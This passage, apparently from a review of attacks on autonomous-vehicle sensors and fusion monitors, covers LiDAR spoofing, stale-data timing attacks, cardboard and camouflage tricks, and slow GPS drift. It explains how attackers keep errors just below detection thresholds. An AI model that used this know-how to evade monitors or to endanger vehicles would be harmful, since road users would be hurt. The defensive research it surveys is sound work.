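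Each step is small enough to pass the motion rule, and together the steps describe a manoeuvre that cars often make.

The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers put a spoofing device behind a target car and moved a cluster of points smoothly back and forth inside the car's frustum. The device and the victim's LiDAR were both stationary, so the test did not show that an attacker could keep aiming at a moving vehicle.

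### How far the box can move

Many fusion systems match a LiDAR box to a camera box by projecting the LiDAR box onto the image and measuring the overlap (intersection over union), as VOGUES does with its boxes. A monitor can set a minimum overlap, and geometry then limits how far a false object can move. An object twice as far away looks half as wide and half as tall. If a box keeps its size and moves straight along the line of sight,

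overlap = (nearer distance / farther distance)²

A box moved from 20 m to 22 m therefore overlaps its old image by (20/22)², or about 0.83. The table shows how far a box of unchanged size can move away before it falls below a given limit:

| Minimum overlap | Car at 20 m | Car at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 m | 2.7 m |
| 0.7 | 3.9 m | 9.8 m |
| 0.5 | 8.3 m | 20.7 m |

In the example with 20 false points, a box of unchanged size would have had an overlap of about 0.61. A limit of 0.9 would have caught it easily but would probably also reject many genuine detections, because detectors do not place boxes that precisely. At a limit of 0.7, an attacker can still shift the detected position of a car 50 m away by nearly 10 m. Much smaller shifts can be dangerous if they change the path the vehicle predicts for the car.

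In their 2025 paper, Hallyburton and Pajic make the much stronger claim that an attacker can move an object more than 40 m while keeping the overlap above 0.9. If the box stays the same size, the object would have to start about 740 m away, far beyond the range at which cars use LiDAR. Moving a car from 20 m to 60 m reduces the overlap to 0.11.

The explanation is in what their calculation lets the attacker change. Appendix B.4 defines the attack as the set of false boxes that maximises

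sum over objects of the distance between true and false position

provided that each overlap stays above a minimum and each box's volume stays within limits. The height, width and length can otherwise vary freely. The preceding appendix says that each dimension should also stay within observed bounds, that vehicles should stay on the ground and that they may only turn about a vertical axis. None of these conditions appears in the formula.

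Suppose a car 1.8 m wide, 1.5 m high and 4.5 m long moves from 20 m to 60 m. To look the same size in the image, its box must become three times as wide and high, or 5.4 m by 4.5 m. If the length stays the same, the volume is 109 m³, which is below the 150 m³ that Hallyburton and Pajic give for an articulated lorry. The box therefore satisfies the volume limit, even though no ordinary road vehicle is 5.4 m wide. A rule that limits the height and width of each class would reject it.

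The box would also have to sink into the road. For a camera 1.7 m above flat ground, the bottom of a more distant object appears closer to the horizon. To match its old image after moving from 20 m to 60 m, the box would need its bottom 3.4 m below the surface. If the box has to stand on the road, the attacker can move a 1.5 m high car at 20 m only about 2 m farther away while keeping the overlap above 0.9, whatever the size of the box. Even a lorry 4 m high can be shifted by 40 m only if it starts at least about 130 m away.

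Two simple handwritten rules, on the size of each object class and its contact with the road, therefore exclude the most extreme versions of this attack. They weaken with distance. The point where a car meets the road shifts by only a third of a degree between 50 m and 60 m, and a slight slope or a nose-down tilt under braking can hide that difference.

### Comparing scene graphs

To counter the frustum attack, Hallyburton and Pajic propose comparing scene graphs, which are graphs of objects and their relations built from each sensor's data. A single bounding box in an image gives little information about distance, but the rest of the image gives more. For example, a van that hides part of a truck must be closer to the camera than the truck.

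In the study, a large pretrained vision-language model is prompted to build a scene graph from the camera image. It returns three-part statements such as "van, in front of, truck". Handwritten geometric rules produce the LiDAR graph by testing pairs of 3D boxes for relations such as "in front of", "left of", "occluding", "following" and "close to".

The one scene described in detail comes from a driving simulator and contains a nearby car, a van and a bicycle at medium distance, and a truck far away. Without an attack, the camera and LiDAR graphs match. When the attacker moves the van's LiDAR box far down the road, the box's projection still fits the image, but the van's relation to the truck no longer matches the one in the camera graph, so comparing the graphs reveals the attack.

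This feasibility study gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions. Large pretrained models are also slow and may describe the same scene in different words each time, so the researchers plan to train smaller models for the task.

A more basic weakness is that relations describe distance only coarsely. Suppose the van is at 25 m and the truck at 60 m, with nothing in between. An attacker can move the van to 40 m without changing their order. "In front of" still holds, and so does "left of" if the van stays on the same line of sight. Only "close to" and "far from" might change, depending on where the rules set their limits. On the motorway in the cruise-control example, there may be no other vehicle nearby, so the car ahead can seem to pull away indefinitely without passing anything.

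The comparison can also fail if the attacker controls the camera's input as well, for example through a pattern or a screen on the van. Both graphs can then contain the same false relation, in which case the comparison raises no alarm.

A more direct check would be to measure the distance a second time, which could be done with radar, stereo cameras, or the sensors of another vehicle with a different viewpoint. The second measurement has to cover the object in question, though. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that LIFE, a defence that uses stereo cameras, would miss the frustum attack because it compares distances at only a few distinctive points in the image, but they did not test this. A system that measured the stereo distance to the car itself should detect a difference between 25 and 32 m.

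### Genuine data at the wrong time

An attacker can also displace objects without creating any false points. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a fusion system combines a current camera image with an old LiDAR scan. Every point in the scan came from a real surface, so checks on shadows and blocked beams don't detect the attack.

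Cameras and LiDARs work at different rates, so the fusion software pairs their data by timestamp. It accepts a pair if

|camera timestamp − LiDAR timestamp| ≤ tolerance

The researchers' test network used a tolerance of 0.1 seconds. The rule applies this tolerance to the reported times, but the harm depends on the difference between the true capture times. An attacker who alters the timestamps or the clock behind them can make the reported times nearly match even when the true capture times are far apart.

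Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame cut the average precision for detecting cars from 84.1 to 9.7 in one fusion model and from 88.8 to 30.5 in another. These scores probably exaggerate the danger, because a box that trails its car by a metre or two can count as a miss. Delaying the camera instead made little difference to detection, but a three-frame camera delay reduced a tracking model's accuracy by 73%.

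Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced tracking accuracy by only 1.4%. The two streams still agreed, so a monitor that checks for conflicts between sensors would also detect little wrong. But at ten frames per second, the planner would be acting on data half a second old, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time.

The researchers replayed old LiDAR scans to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

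Unlike the other attackers considered here, this one needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for instance through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment system or a compromised supplier. Shahriar and colleagues did not test the attack on a real vehicle. The attack still matters for monitors because accidental clock faults can cause the same misalignment.

The researchers trained a detector that measures how well the last three camera images match their LiDAR scans. For a constant delay, it ranked an attacked sequence as more suspicious than a clean one 97% to 99% of the time. For random delays, the rate fell to between 88% and 92%, because some pairs still lined up by chance.

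They also suggest comparing the sensor data with the vehicle's own motion. If the wheels have turned but the LiDAR scene has not moved, the scan is a repeat. The check works less well for a constant delay at steady speed, because each scan shows the expected movement, only late. Signed timestamps, sequence numbers and several independent clocks would address the cause, provided the attacker has not taken over the component that signs the data.

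### Protecting the laser pulses

The checks so far examine the point cloud after the false points are in it, but a LiDAR can also try to reject false echoes as they arrive. Light travels 0.3 m in a nanosecond and has to go out and back, so a one-nanosecond error in an echo's arrival time shifts the point by 0.15 m. The random clusters of Hallyburton and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 0.1 m along the line of sight, which corresponds to timing accurate to within about 0.7 nanoseconds.

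An attacker can achieve such timing only if the LiDAR's pulses are predictable. According to You and colleagues, the earliest spoofing device replayed the pulses it received, so it could create points only farther away than itself. To create a nearer point, the device has to fire before the real pulse reaches it, so the attacker has to predict when that pulse will arrive. This is possible with older LiDARs because they fire at regular intervals.

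Newer models use two protections. One randomly varies the interval between pulses. If the interval varies by 100 nanoseconds, points meant for one spot scatter over 15 m, and the cluster no longer looks like a car. The other, pulse fingerprinting, gives the outgoing light a pattern, such as a particular spacing between two pulses. The receiver then rejects echoes that do not match the pattern.

Both protections target an attacker who fires ahead of time. A device that receives a pulse and sends a faithful copy back a moment later does not need to predict anything, and its copy carries the right pattern. It can create false points only behind itself, using beams that hit it. Those limits would rule out most fake objects, but they still allow one version of the frustum attack, in which the device is on the target car and the false points lie behind it. A few points could be enough, since Hallyburton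 and colleagues found that even two sometimes worked at the best distance. Whether a device could respond quickly and accurately enough on a protected LiDAR is a separate engineering question.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, NDSS 2024) tested attacks on nine LiDAR models. Most earlier work, including the frustum experiment, had used a single older model, the VLP-16. Protections in newer models made it much harder to inject an object of a chosen shape. But the researchers found a way to hide objects from newer LiDARs by firing pulses at a high rate without matching the sensor's timing. The false echoes replace the real ones and appear at scattered distances, so the detector no longer finds the object's shape.

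A follow-up study at NDSS in 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, adapted the removal attack to LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting. The researchers also built a system that tracks and aims at a moving vehicle, which the 2021 experiment lacked. They spoofed a LiDAR from up to 110 m away, and their removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against a car driving at 60 km/h.

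*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks the sensor with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. The interference disturbs the sensor's electronics, and on five commercial LiDARs it could add points, remove them or switch the sensor off. Shielding the electronics is the natural protection, since the interference does not have to imitate a reflected pulse.

Pulse protection therefore makes a carefully placed false car much less likely, but an attacker can still blind part of the LiDAR's view. Blinding is easier for a monitor to detect, because a sector full of scattered points, or with none where the road should be, does not look like an ordinary street. The vehicle should then treat the sector as unknown instead of empty and slow down until another sensor has covered it. Heavy rain, spray and dust also scatter points, so the vehicle will sometimes slow down when nobody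 is attacking it.

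## Small position errors that change a predicted path

The frustum attack can move a car's reported position by several metres. Much smaller errors can also make a vehicle brake, because its planner reacts to other road users' predicted paths as well as their positions. If a parked car's reported position shifts gradually towards the lane, the planner may treat the car as pulling out.

### From recent positions to a predicted path

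A predictor uses each object's track to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds, and the planner then chooses a path that stays clear of it. The simplest predictor assumes that the object keeps its current speed:

predicted movement = (change in reported position / time between reports) × seconds predicted ahead

Suppose the reported position of a parked car shifts 0.1 m towards the lane every half-second. The car appears to move at 0.2 m/s, so a four-second prediction moves it 0.8 m closer, eight times the size of each shift. After two seconds of drift, the reported position is already wrong by 0.4 m, so the predicted path ends 1.2 m from the car's true position. A vehicle 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m free on each side. If the parked car stands 0.3 m outside the lane, the true gap between it and the vehicle's path is 1.15 m, and the two predicted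 paths overlap by 0.05 m.

Many predictors are neural networks, and small errors can change their output much more than they change the result of this formula. In *DTP-Attack* (2026), changing an object's past positions by less than 0.45 m made predictors give the wrong intention for it in 41% to 81% of cases.

### Detector noise and motion limits

The drift in the example is no larger than a good detector's ordinary errors. *MambaFusion* (2026) presents a multi-sensor detector with an average position error of 0.25 m and an average speed error of 0.22 m/s on nuScenes. *RLG-TPV* (2026) lists errors of 0.50 m and 0.26 m/s for a detector that uses cameras and radar.

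These averages cover ten classes of object, so the errors for parked cars alone may be smaller. They also don't show how much the position error changes between frames, and only a changing error gives a parked car a false speed. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) points out that common accuracy scores do not capture stability between frames. Some movement is normal even in human labels. *MS3D* (2023) shows a parked car whose hand-drawn boxes shifted over a sequence of 197 frames.

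The drift also stays within a limit on acceleration. Going from rest to 0.2 m/s in half a second takes an acceleration of 0.4 m/s², which is less than a car normally has when pulling away.

A stricter rule would use the fact that cars cannot slide sideways. The attacker would then have to turn the box and move it forwards too. At an angle of 20° to the road, a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s requires a forward speed of 0.55 m/s, which puts the box 1.1 m too far forward after two seconds. An error of that size is much easier to detect with the LiDAR grid of Buerkle and colleagues. But the rule needs an allowance for noise, and with an allowance of 0.3 m/s the original drift still passes. The rule is weaker still for moving cars, because a car driving at 10 m/s can drift sideways at 0.4 m/s by turning only about 2°.

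### Cardboard beside a parked car

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* tested whether an attacker could cause such errors without tampering with the victim's software. The researchers placed small objects, such as sheets of cardboard, near a parked car. The objects added LiDAR points that distorted the car's apparent shape, so the detector still reported a car but misplaced its bounding box slightly or rotated it. Most position errors were within 1 m. The researchers assumed the attacker had detailed knowledge of the victim's detector, tracker and predictor.

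The two predictors in the study each used five past states of the parked car, and the newest one mattered most. Without an attack, the parked car's predicted path stayed an average of 6.3 m from the victim's planned path. For one predictor, altering the oldest state reduced this distance to 5.9 m, while altering the newest reduced it to 3.9 m. For the other, altering the newest state reduced it to 2.7 m. The researchers therefore aimed for a large error at one chosen point on the victim's approach instead of a steady drift, which the attack does not need.

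They simulated the attack on 100 recorded scenes from nuScenes at four speeds each. At best, the false predicted path crossed the victim's planned path in 63% of cases. They call this the collision rate, though no vehicles collided. Even a weaker version, which allowed fewer trial placements, made the planner brake suddenly, accelerate or change lanes in more than half of the 400 cases.

In road tests at 5 and 10 km/h, the attack changed the planned path by more than 1 m on average in 18 of 20 runs. Cardboard placed at random did not do so in any of ten runs. The software processed data recorded on these drives, so the tests show what the planner would have chosen, not how a car under its control would have behaved. When the researchers moved each sheet by 0.3 m, the attack worked in only one of five runs. Its effect also faded once the victim car had passed the chosen point, so a car that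 braked might soon resume normal driving.

These are the 400 attack scenes of which PercepGuard, as mentioned earlier, flagged only four.

### A fixed pattern that seems to move

A fixed pattern can make a vehicle's perceived position drift steadily. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, from May 2026, describes a printed-style camouflage for the body of a vehicle. As the victim approaches, its viewing angle changes, and its camera-based detector misplaces the camouflaged vehicle by a growing amount. The attacker doesn't need a screen, a projector or precise timing.

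The researchers added the pattern digitally to 220 recorded scenes from nuScenes. In the two largest groups of scenes, they designed it on some scenes and tested it on others. Across three detectors, the average error in the reported position was 0.12 m in the first frame, 0.29 m in the second and 0.52 m in the third. The error grew at each step in 71% of cases.

nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains. If the attack used those frames, the false sideways speed was about 0.4 m/s, twice that in the parked-car example. The vehicle seemed to be cutting into the victim's lane, and the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55% of cases with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and 62% with another.

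Checks over time may accept this drift because the vehicle keeps its correct label and the design process penalises changes in the box's size, angle and confidence score. A shift of 0.23 m between frames leaves most of a car's box overlapping its previous position, so it easily passes the 30% overlap rule of Balakrishnan and colleagues. The false speed is also well below 1.4 m/s, which the motion check of Buerkle and colleagues would miss with a 1 m/s error margin. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* mentions consistency checks and sensor fusion as possible defences but does not test them.

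A LiDAR would still measure the vehicle's true position. But with the cell size and margin used earlier, the grid check is guaranteed to detect only errors larger than 0.42 m plus an allowance for the object's uncertain edge. The average error in the third frame, 0.52 m, is close to that limit, and the average errors in the first two frames are below it.

The study's highest success rate, 87.5%, comes from a group of only eight scenes, and the researchers designed and tested the pattern on those same scenes. They also chose scenes in which the viewing angle changed substantially. Without that selection, the final position error for one detector fell from 0.68 to 0.48 m. Patterns rarely worked on detectors they weren't designed for, where the final error was at most 0.13 m. No one printed the pattern or drove past it, and the tests used recorded scenes, in which the victim cannot react to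 the attack.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) uses simulations that give some idea of what a vehicle that can react would do. The attacker is another vehicle that shares false sensor data. Shifts of up to 0.5 m per frame over three frames produced about 1.4 m of accumulated tracking error, which the predictor enlarged to an average error of roughly 3 to 5 m. When the victim's software controlled the simulated car, the car braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs.

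A tracker offers little protection against such a drift, because a Kalman filter turns a series of small false movements into a false speed. Cruder attacks disrupt the tracker instead. In *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, November 2026), digital changes to camera images made detectors report large numbers of small false boxes. With one detector, a combined score for finding objects and keeping their identities fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. When the same change was applied to every image, most of the false objects were birds or chairs. A monitor could flag large numbers of chairs in a street much more easily than a car whose reported position drifts by half a metre.

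### Stricter rules and less sensitive models

The 2024 LiDAR study tested three defences meant to reduce the harm. The table shows how often the false predicted path still crossed the victim's path.

| Defence | Paths that crossed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | None |
| Limit on changes in heading | 25% | False alarm rate not reported |
| Adversarial training | 35% | Slightly less accurate predictions |
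| Random changes inside the detector | 18% | Five detector runs per frame |

The first defence is a handwritten rule. A car can turn only by moving, so its heading can change between frames by at most

speed × time between frames × tan(maximum steering angle) / distance between the axles

The rule flagged 178 of the 400 attack scenes, far more than PercepGuard did, because the attack often made the parked car's heading swing round or even reverse. The software then replaced the suspicious values with ones predicted from earlier frames.

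The missing false alarm rate matters because the rule could often flag parked cars when nobody is attacking. With the study's settings and half-second frames, the rule limits a car that appears to move at 0.2 m/s to a turn of less than 4° per frame, but *MambaFusion* reports an average heading error of about 17° over all classes. At 10 m/s, the rule allows a turn of almost 180° and would catch very little. It also would not help against the fixed camouflage, which preserves the heading.

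The researchers tried adversarial training, in which they trained the predictor further on examples of their own attack. This reduced the share of crossing paths only from 40% to 35%, and it slightly raised the average error at the end of the predicted path in ordinary scenes, from 2.18 to 2.22 m. It also requires the defender to know the attack in advance. Random changes inside the detector worked better because the attacker could no longer predict exactly where the box would end up, but this defense runs the detector five times, which may be too slow for a moving car.

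A predictor can also average its predictions over several slightly altered versions of an object's past positions, a method called randomised smoothing. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests it against attacks that move past positions by up to 1 m while respecting the physics of driving. On recordings from German roundabouts, attacks of up to 0.25 m raised one predictor's average error from 0.12 to 4.99 m. Smoothing in both training and use reduced the error under attack to 0.49 m, but tripled the error without an attack to 0.38 m. It helped the same predictor very little on a different dataset. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to give a proven limit on the effect of small changes, and demonstrates this for pedestrians.

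Smoothing helps when a small change makes a neural network overreact. It does not remove a steady drift, because the altered versions all contain the same drift and the random changes cancel out. In the parked-car example, the simple formula would still predict that the car moves 0.8 m.

### Tests for accumulated bias

Normal errors fall on both sides of the true value, whereas an attacker who wants to shift an object's measured position has to push it mostly one way. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, apply two tests to the residuals, which are the differences between measured and predicted values. The first looks for one-sided errors by ranking recent residuals by absolute size and comparing the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones. The second checks whether the residuals rise and fall in a random order.

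In a simulation of a small ground robot, the researchers set each check to a false alarm rate of about 5%. When an attack biased the speed readings in one direction, the ranking test raised an alarm 99.8% of the time, while two standard checks of residual size did so less than 4% of the time. An adaptive attacker can still push some readings to the size limit and balance them with small errors in the other direction, but over a long period the ranking test allows this for at most about 29% of readings.

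These tests protected the robot's own sensors and would probably work less well for tracked objects. The monitor can use the robot's motor commands to predict how the robot should move, but it doesn't have another car's commands. Once the tracker estimates that a parked car is moving at 0.2 m/s, it predicts the next false position correctly, and the residuals are balanced again. A monitor could instead test whether the car has moved from its first position, but a car that was really pulling out would also fail.

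The monitor also has little time to detect an attack. The ranking test needs at least six residuals on the same side to raise an alarm at the 5% level, and the robot simulation used 100 readings, or five seconds of data. The camouflage attack needed only three frames. A real detector runs at a higher frame rate than the labelled data, but errors in closely spaced frames tend to be similar, so each frame adds less evidence.

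### Measuring speed with radar

A radar measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal, so a shifted box cannot create a false reading. But it measures only movement towards or away from the sensor. For a parked car 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side, a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s would change the radar reading by 0.03 m/s, which is probably too little to distinguish real movement from false movement.

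Radar would be more useful if combined with the rule against sliding sideways. A false report that obeys the rule must include forward movement, 0.55 m/s in the earlier example, and radar might detect that the car is not moving forwards. Radar would also help against the attacks by Hallyburton and colleagues that made a car seem to speed up or slow down along the line of sight. There appears to be no published test of radar speed measurements against a false sideways drift.

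The monitor would need to compare the radar reading with the camera's result before fusion combines them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five fusion systems with blurred and distorted camera images. Performance fell sharply even though the radar data were intact, because the systems relied mainly on the camera. The researchers recommend checking the sensors against each other but did not test drifting objects. An attacker with a suitable transmitter could also falsify the radar. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) demonstrates false distances and speeds that change together as they would in a real emergency stop.

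### Planning with uncertain positions

A planner can also take the uncertainty into account. With an average speed error of 0.22 m/s, the predicted movement of the parked car over four seconds is 0.8 m, give or take about 0.9 m, a range that includes standing still. If the planner brakes hard whenever any part of that range enters its path, it will brake hard for many parked cars, but if it waits until the whole range is in its path, it may react late to a car that is pulling out.

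Slowing gently while collecting more evidence is a reasonable compromise. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, 40 m from the parked car, can stop in time by braking at 1.25 m/s². If it waits two seconds before slowing, it needs 2.5 m/s², still below the camouflage study's threshold for hard braking. By then, a car that is really pulling out has usually moved much farther, and an attacker must have sustained a growing error that a LiDAR is more likely to expose. At 15 m/s and 60 m, the same delay raises the required braking to 3.75 m/s², so the planner would have to start slowing earlier. None of these attack studies tested such a planner.

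## A satellite position that drifts slowly off course

An attacker can also spoof the signals of GPS or another satellite navigation system so that a car's receiver miscalculates the car's own position. The car then steers to correct an error that does not exist.

A small error in the reported position can take a car to the edge of its lane within seconds. A car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m free on each side. If its reported position drifts to the left at 0.1 m/s, the controller moves the car to the right at the same rate to keep the reported position centred. After 8.5 seconds the real car reaches the edge of the lane, but its reported position is still in the middle. No speed, position or heading in the perception report is unusual. At 15 m/s, a heading only 0.4° off the direction of the lane is enough to move the car sideways this fast.

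### How a vehicle combines its position sources

High-end satellite receivers are accurate to a few centimetres when ground stations send them corrections, but the atmosphere and reflections from buildings can degrade the signal, so vehicles also use other sources. *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes the usual combinations. Drones and ground robots track their movement with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and ground robots also count the turns of their wheels. Self-driving cars need to know which lane they are in, so they also match sensor data against a detailed map. With LiDAR, they find the place on the map where the latest scan fits best.

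Most of these systems combine the sources with a Kalman filter. In Baidu's Apollo software, which Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied in detail, the filter receives inertial data 200 times a second, a LiDAR position five times a second and a satellite position once a second. It uses the inertial data to predict where the car should be and then corrects the prediction with each new position. In one dimension,

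new estimate = prediction + K × (measured position − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the measurement, both expressed as variances. A confident filter has a small P and changes little in response to any single reading.

A monitor can test the residual, the difference in the brackets, before the filter uses it. A common rule treats a reading as an outlier if

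(measured position − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.841

If errors follow a normal distribution, this test rejects about 5% of genuine readings. If P + R is 0.25 m², a typical error of 0.5 m, the largest residual that passes is 0.98 m. A sudden jump of 50 m scores 10,000, so the filter rejects it. A drift of 0.1 m/s adds 0.1 m between satellite readings, so each new reading scores 0.04 if the filter has accepted the earlier ones. The drift passes because the test compares each reading with an estimate that the previous false readings have already moved.

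### Ships at an airport

The best-known real cases are sudden jumps in position. In 2017, satellite receivers on ships in the Black Sea placed the ships at an airport. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 24 ships were affected and that experts suspected a defence against drones, some of which land automatically when they seem to be in a no-fly zone. Shen and colleagues cite a longer investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events in Russia from 2016 onwards, affecting 1,311 civilian ships.

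Receivers on ships and aircraft commonly check whether the measured distances to all the satellites agree on a single position. This check exposes one faulty satellite, but it can miss a spoofer who calculates all the false signals for the same false position. Comparing the position with a nautical chart would have ruled out the airport, since a ship under way cannot be on land, but not a false position in open water 200 m from the true one. Counts of spoofed ships probably miss many plausible false positions, because a crew has little reason to report a position that looks right.

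In March 2025 the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly expressed grave concern about growing interference with satellite navigation. They asked governments to keep enough conventional navigation equipment in service as a backup, which would give crews a position that does not depend on satellites.

### When fusion rejects the honest sensor

Many engineers expected sensor fusion to defeat satellite spoofing because it combines satellite positions with LiDAR positions, and Shen and colleagues found that it usually does. They searched for the largest sideways error that ten seconds of false satellite readings could cause in Apollo's filter. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, this error was less than 8 cm. On a real drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California, it stayed below 0.895 m, the error needed to push a car off a local road, in 76% of the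 ten-second windows. The first false reading could move the estimate by 6 cm at most, and five LiDAR positions then pulled it back before the next false reading arrived.

In 14% of the windows, however, the error passed 2 m and grew exponentially. These windows tended to begin when both the filter's estimate and the LiDAR matching result were uncertain. For example, if each LiDAR position removes 30% of the error, 17% remains after five of them. If high LiDAR uncertainty reduces each correction to 5%, 77% remains, and the next false reading adds to it. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the true LiDAR positions fail the outlier test and the filter discards them. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over, because the car is then navigating by the attacker's signal and its inertial sensors alone.

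An attacker cannot see or choose these moments of low confidence, so in FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker waits for them. The attacker follows the victim in another car, keeps the false position at a small constant offset and checks whether the victim strays from the centre of its lane. If it does, the attacker increases the offset rapidly.

The researchers applied this to recorded sensor data from six drives: the one in Sunnyvale and five from a Korean dataset, two of them on motorways. They picked Korean drives on which the filter was most confident, which should make the attack harder. The table gives the share of starting points from which the attack succeeded.

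| Test | Off the road | Into the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each of the six drives, average | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Settings chosen on other drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Sunnyvale, both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Sunnyvale, constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Sunnyvale, growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Sunnyvale, random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The figures usually quoted are in the first row, and they assume an attack of up to two minutes with settings the researchers selected afterwards. The best settings differed for every drive. The second row is closer to what an attacker could expect after practising on a car of the same model. Successful attacks took less than 30 seconds on average.

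The constant offset alone rarely worked, so good fusion does protect against a patient attacker who doesn't adapt. The 8.5 seconds in the lane example applies if the position estimate follows the drift completely. If the filter's uncertainty is low and the LiDAR is working, the estimate would follow only a small part of the drift.

In a simulator, the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one run and a stop sign in another, but no real self-driving car was spoofed in the study. Apollo's object detection was working, but only its positioning software is responsible for detecting that the car has left its lane. Apollo's positioning filter was the only production-grade one available to the public. Two simpler filters did worse against FusionRipper, which succeeded every time, but they were so inaccurate that even random offsets pushed the car off the road in over 95% of attempts.

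### Monitors based on the laws of motion

The outlier test checks one reading at a time. A monitor can also add up small discrepancies and compare the readings with a more exact model of how the vehicle moves. Such a monitor relies on physical invariants, which Akowuah and Kong define as properties that always hold for a physical system because its motion follows physical laws.

SAVIOR, the system of Quinonez and colleagues, uses the standard equations of motion for a four-rotor drone or a car. Recorded trips supply the values that vary between vehicles, such as a drone's mass and the thrust of its rotors. During a flight, the monitor uses the commands sent to the motors to predict the next sensor readings. For each sensor it keeps a running total:

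new total = max(0, old total + |residual| − b)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit τ. The constant b allows for normal errors. For example, with b = 0.3 and τ = 2, a residual that stays at 0.5 adds 0.2 to the total at each reading and triggers an alarm at the eleventh, while a residual that stays at 0.2 never triggers one.

SAVIOR detected a false GPS position on a drone within 0.2 seconds and a false offset of 0.5 m in the camera data of a small self-driving car within 0.1 seconds. In tests with false rotation readings on the drone, it detected nearly every attack at a false alarm rate below 2%. An earlier monitor with a simpler model of motion matched that detection rate only at a false alarm rate of about 40%.

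These attacks all added a fixed error. Quinonez and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that keeps the running total exactly at the limit. By design it never raises an alarm, so they measured how far it could push the drone. When the attack falsified the GPS position of a hovering drone, the drone moved off target, but less with SAVIOR than with the earlier monitor. When it falsified the altitude for 20 seconds, the drone crashed with the earlier monitor, but with SAVIOR it lost some height and then recovered.

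This kind of monitor therefore limits how fast an undetected error can grow, but not necessarily how large it becomes. Once the total has reached the limit, the adaptive attack can keep every residual at b. At five satellite readings a second, a drift of 0.1 m/s moves each reading by 0.02 m. If the predictions follow the false readings, any value of b above 0.02 m lets the drift continue indefinitely. Engineers cannot make b arbitrarily small, because it has to exceed the average residual in normal flight to keep the total from climbing when there is no attack.

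Better equations would not remove the problem entirely. Quinonez and colleagues point out that if engineers could predict a vehicle's behaviour perfectly, it would not need sensors. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) proves that, under a stability condition, false GPS data alone can push a drone arbitrarily far off course and remain almost undetectable to any monitor that has only satellite and inertial data.

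Wind also limits how strict the monitor can be. In simulation, a strong gust moved the drone in ways its motor commands did not account for, and SAVIOR raised false alarms. Adding a wind sensor prevented them. The researchers tested the real drone only in calm conditions, and they injected all false readings through software instead of radio signals.

### Comparing the position with the camera image

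A camera gives a monitor information that a satellite spoofer does not control. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses it to check whether the view changes as the reported movement implies. The program finds distinctive points in the image, such as the corners of buildings, and calculates their 3D positions from successive frames. It then uses the car's reported movement to predict where the points should appear in the next frame. If the car is driving straight ahead but its reported position slides sideways, the predicted positions don't match those in the image. The average mismatch is the error score, and a score above 40 raises an alarm.

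A sudden jump needs a different rule. If the reported position changes by a large distance while the camera shows an unbroken view of the same street, the program treats the position as false.

PhyScout's developers assume an attacker who can spoof any of the car's sensors, reliably and from more than 10 m away. They exclude attackers who change many parts of the camera image at once, attackers inside the car's network, and driving in thick fog or very dim light. For satellite spoofing, the most important assumption is that the camera data remain trustworthy. In their simulator tests, they wrote false positions directly into Apollo's messages, which made the attack steadier than one carried out by radio would be.

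In the gradual drift test, the reported position moved by 0.2 m in each of ten frames, and the error score rose to 132. At ten frames a second, which would be slow for a driving camera, the position would drift sideways at 2 m/s, 20 times as fast as in the lane example. A drift of 0.1 m/s would move it by only 0.01 m per frame. If the score shrank in proportion, it would be about 7, far below the limit of 40. Xu and colleagues also chose their limits to separate the normal and attacked drives they ran, so the results provide little evidence about slower drifts.

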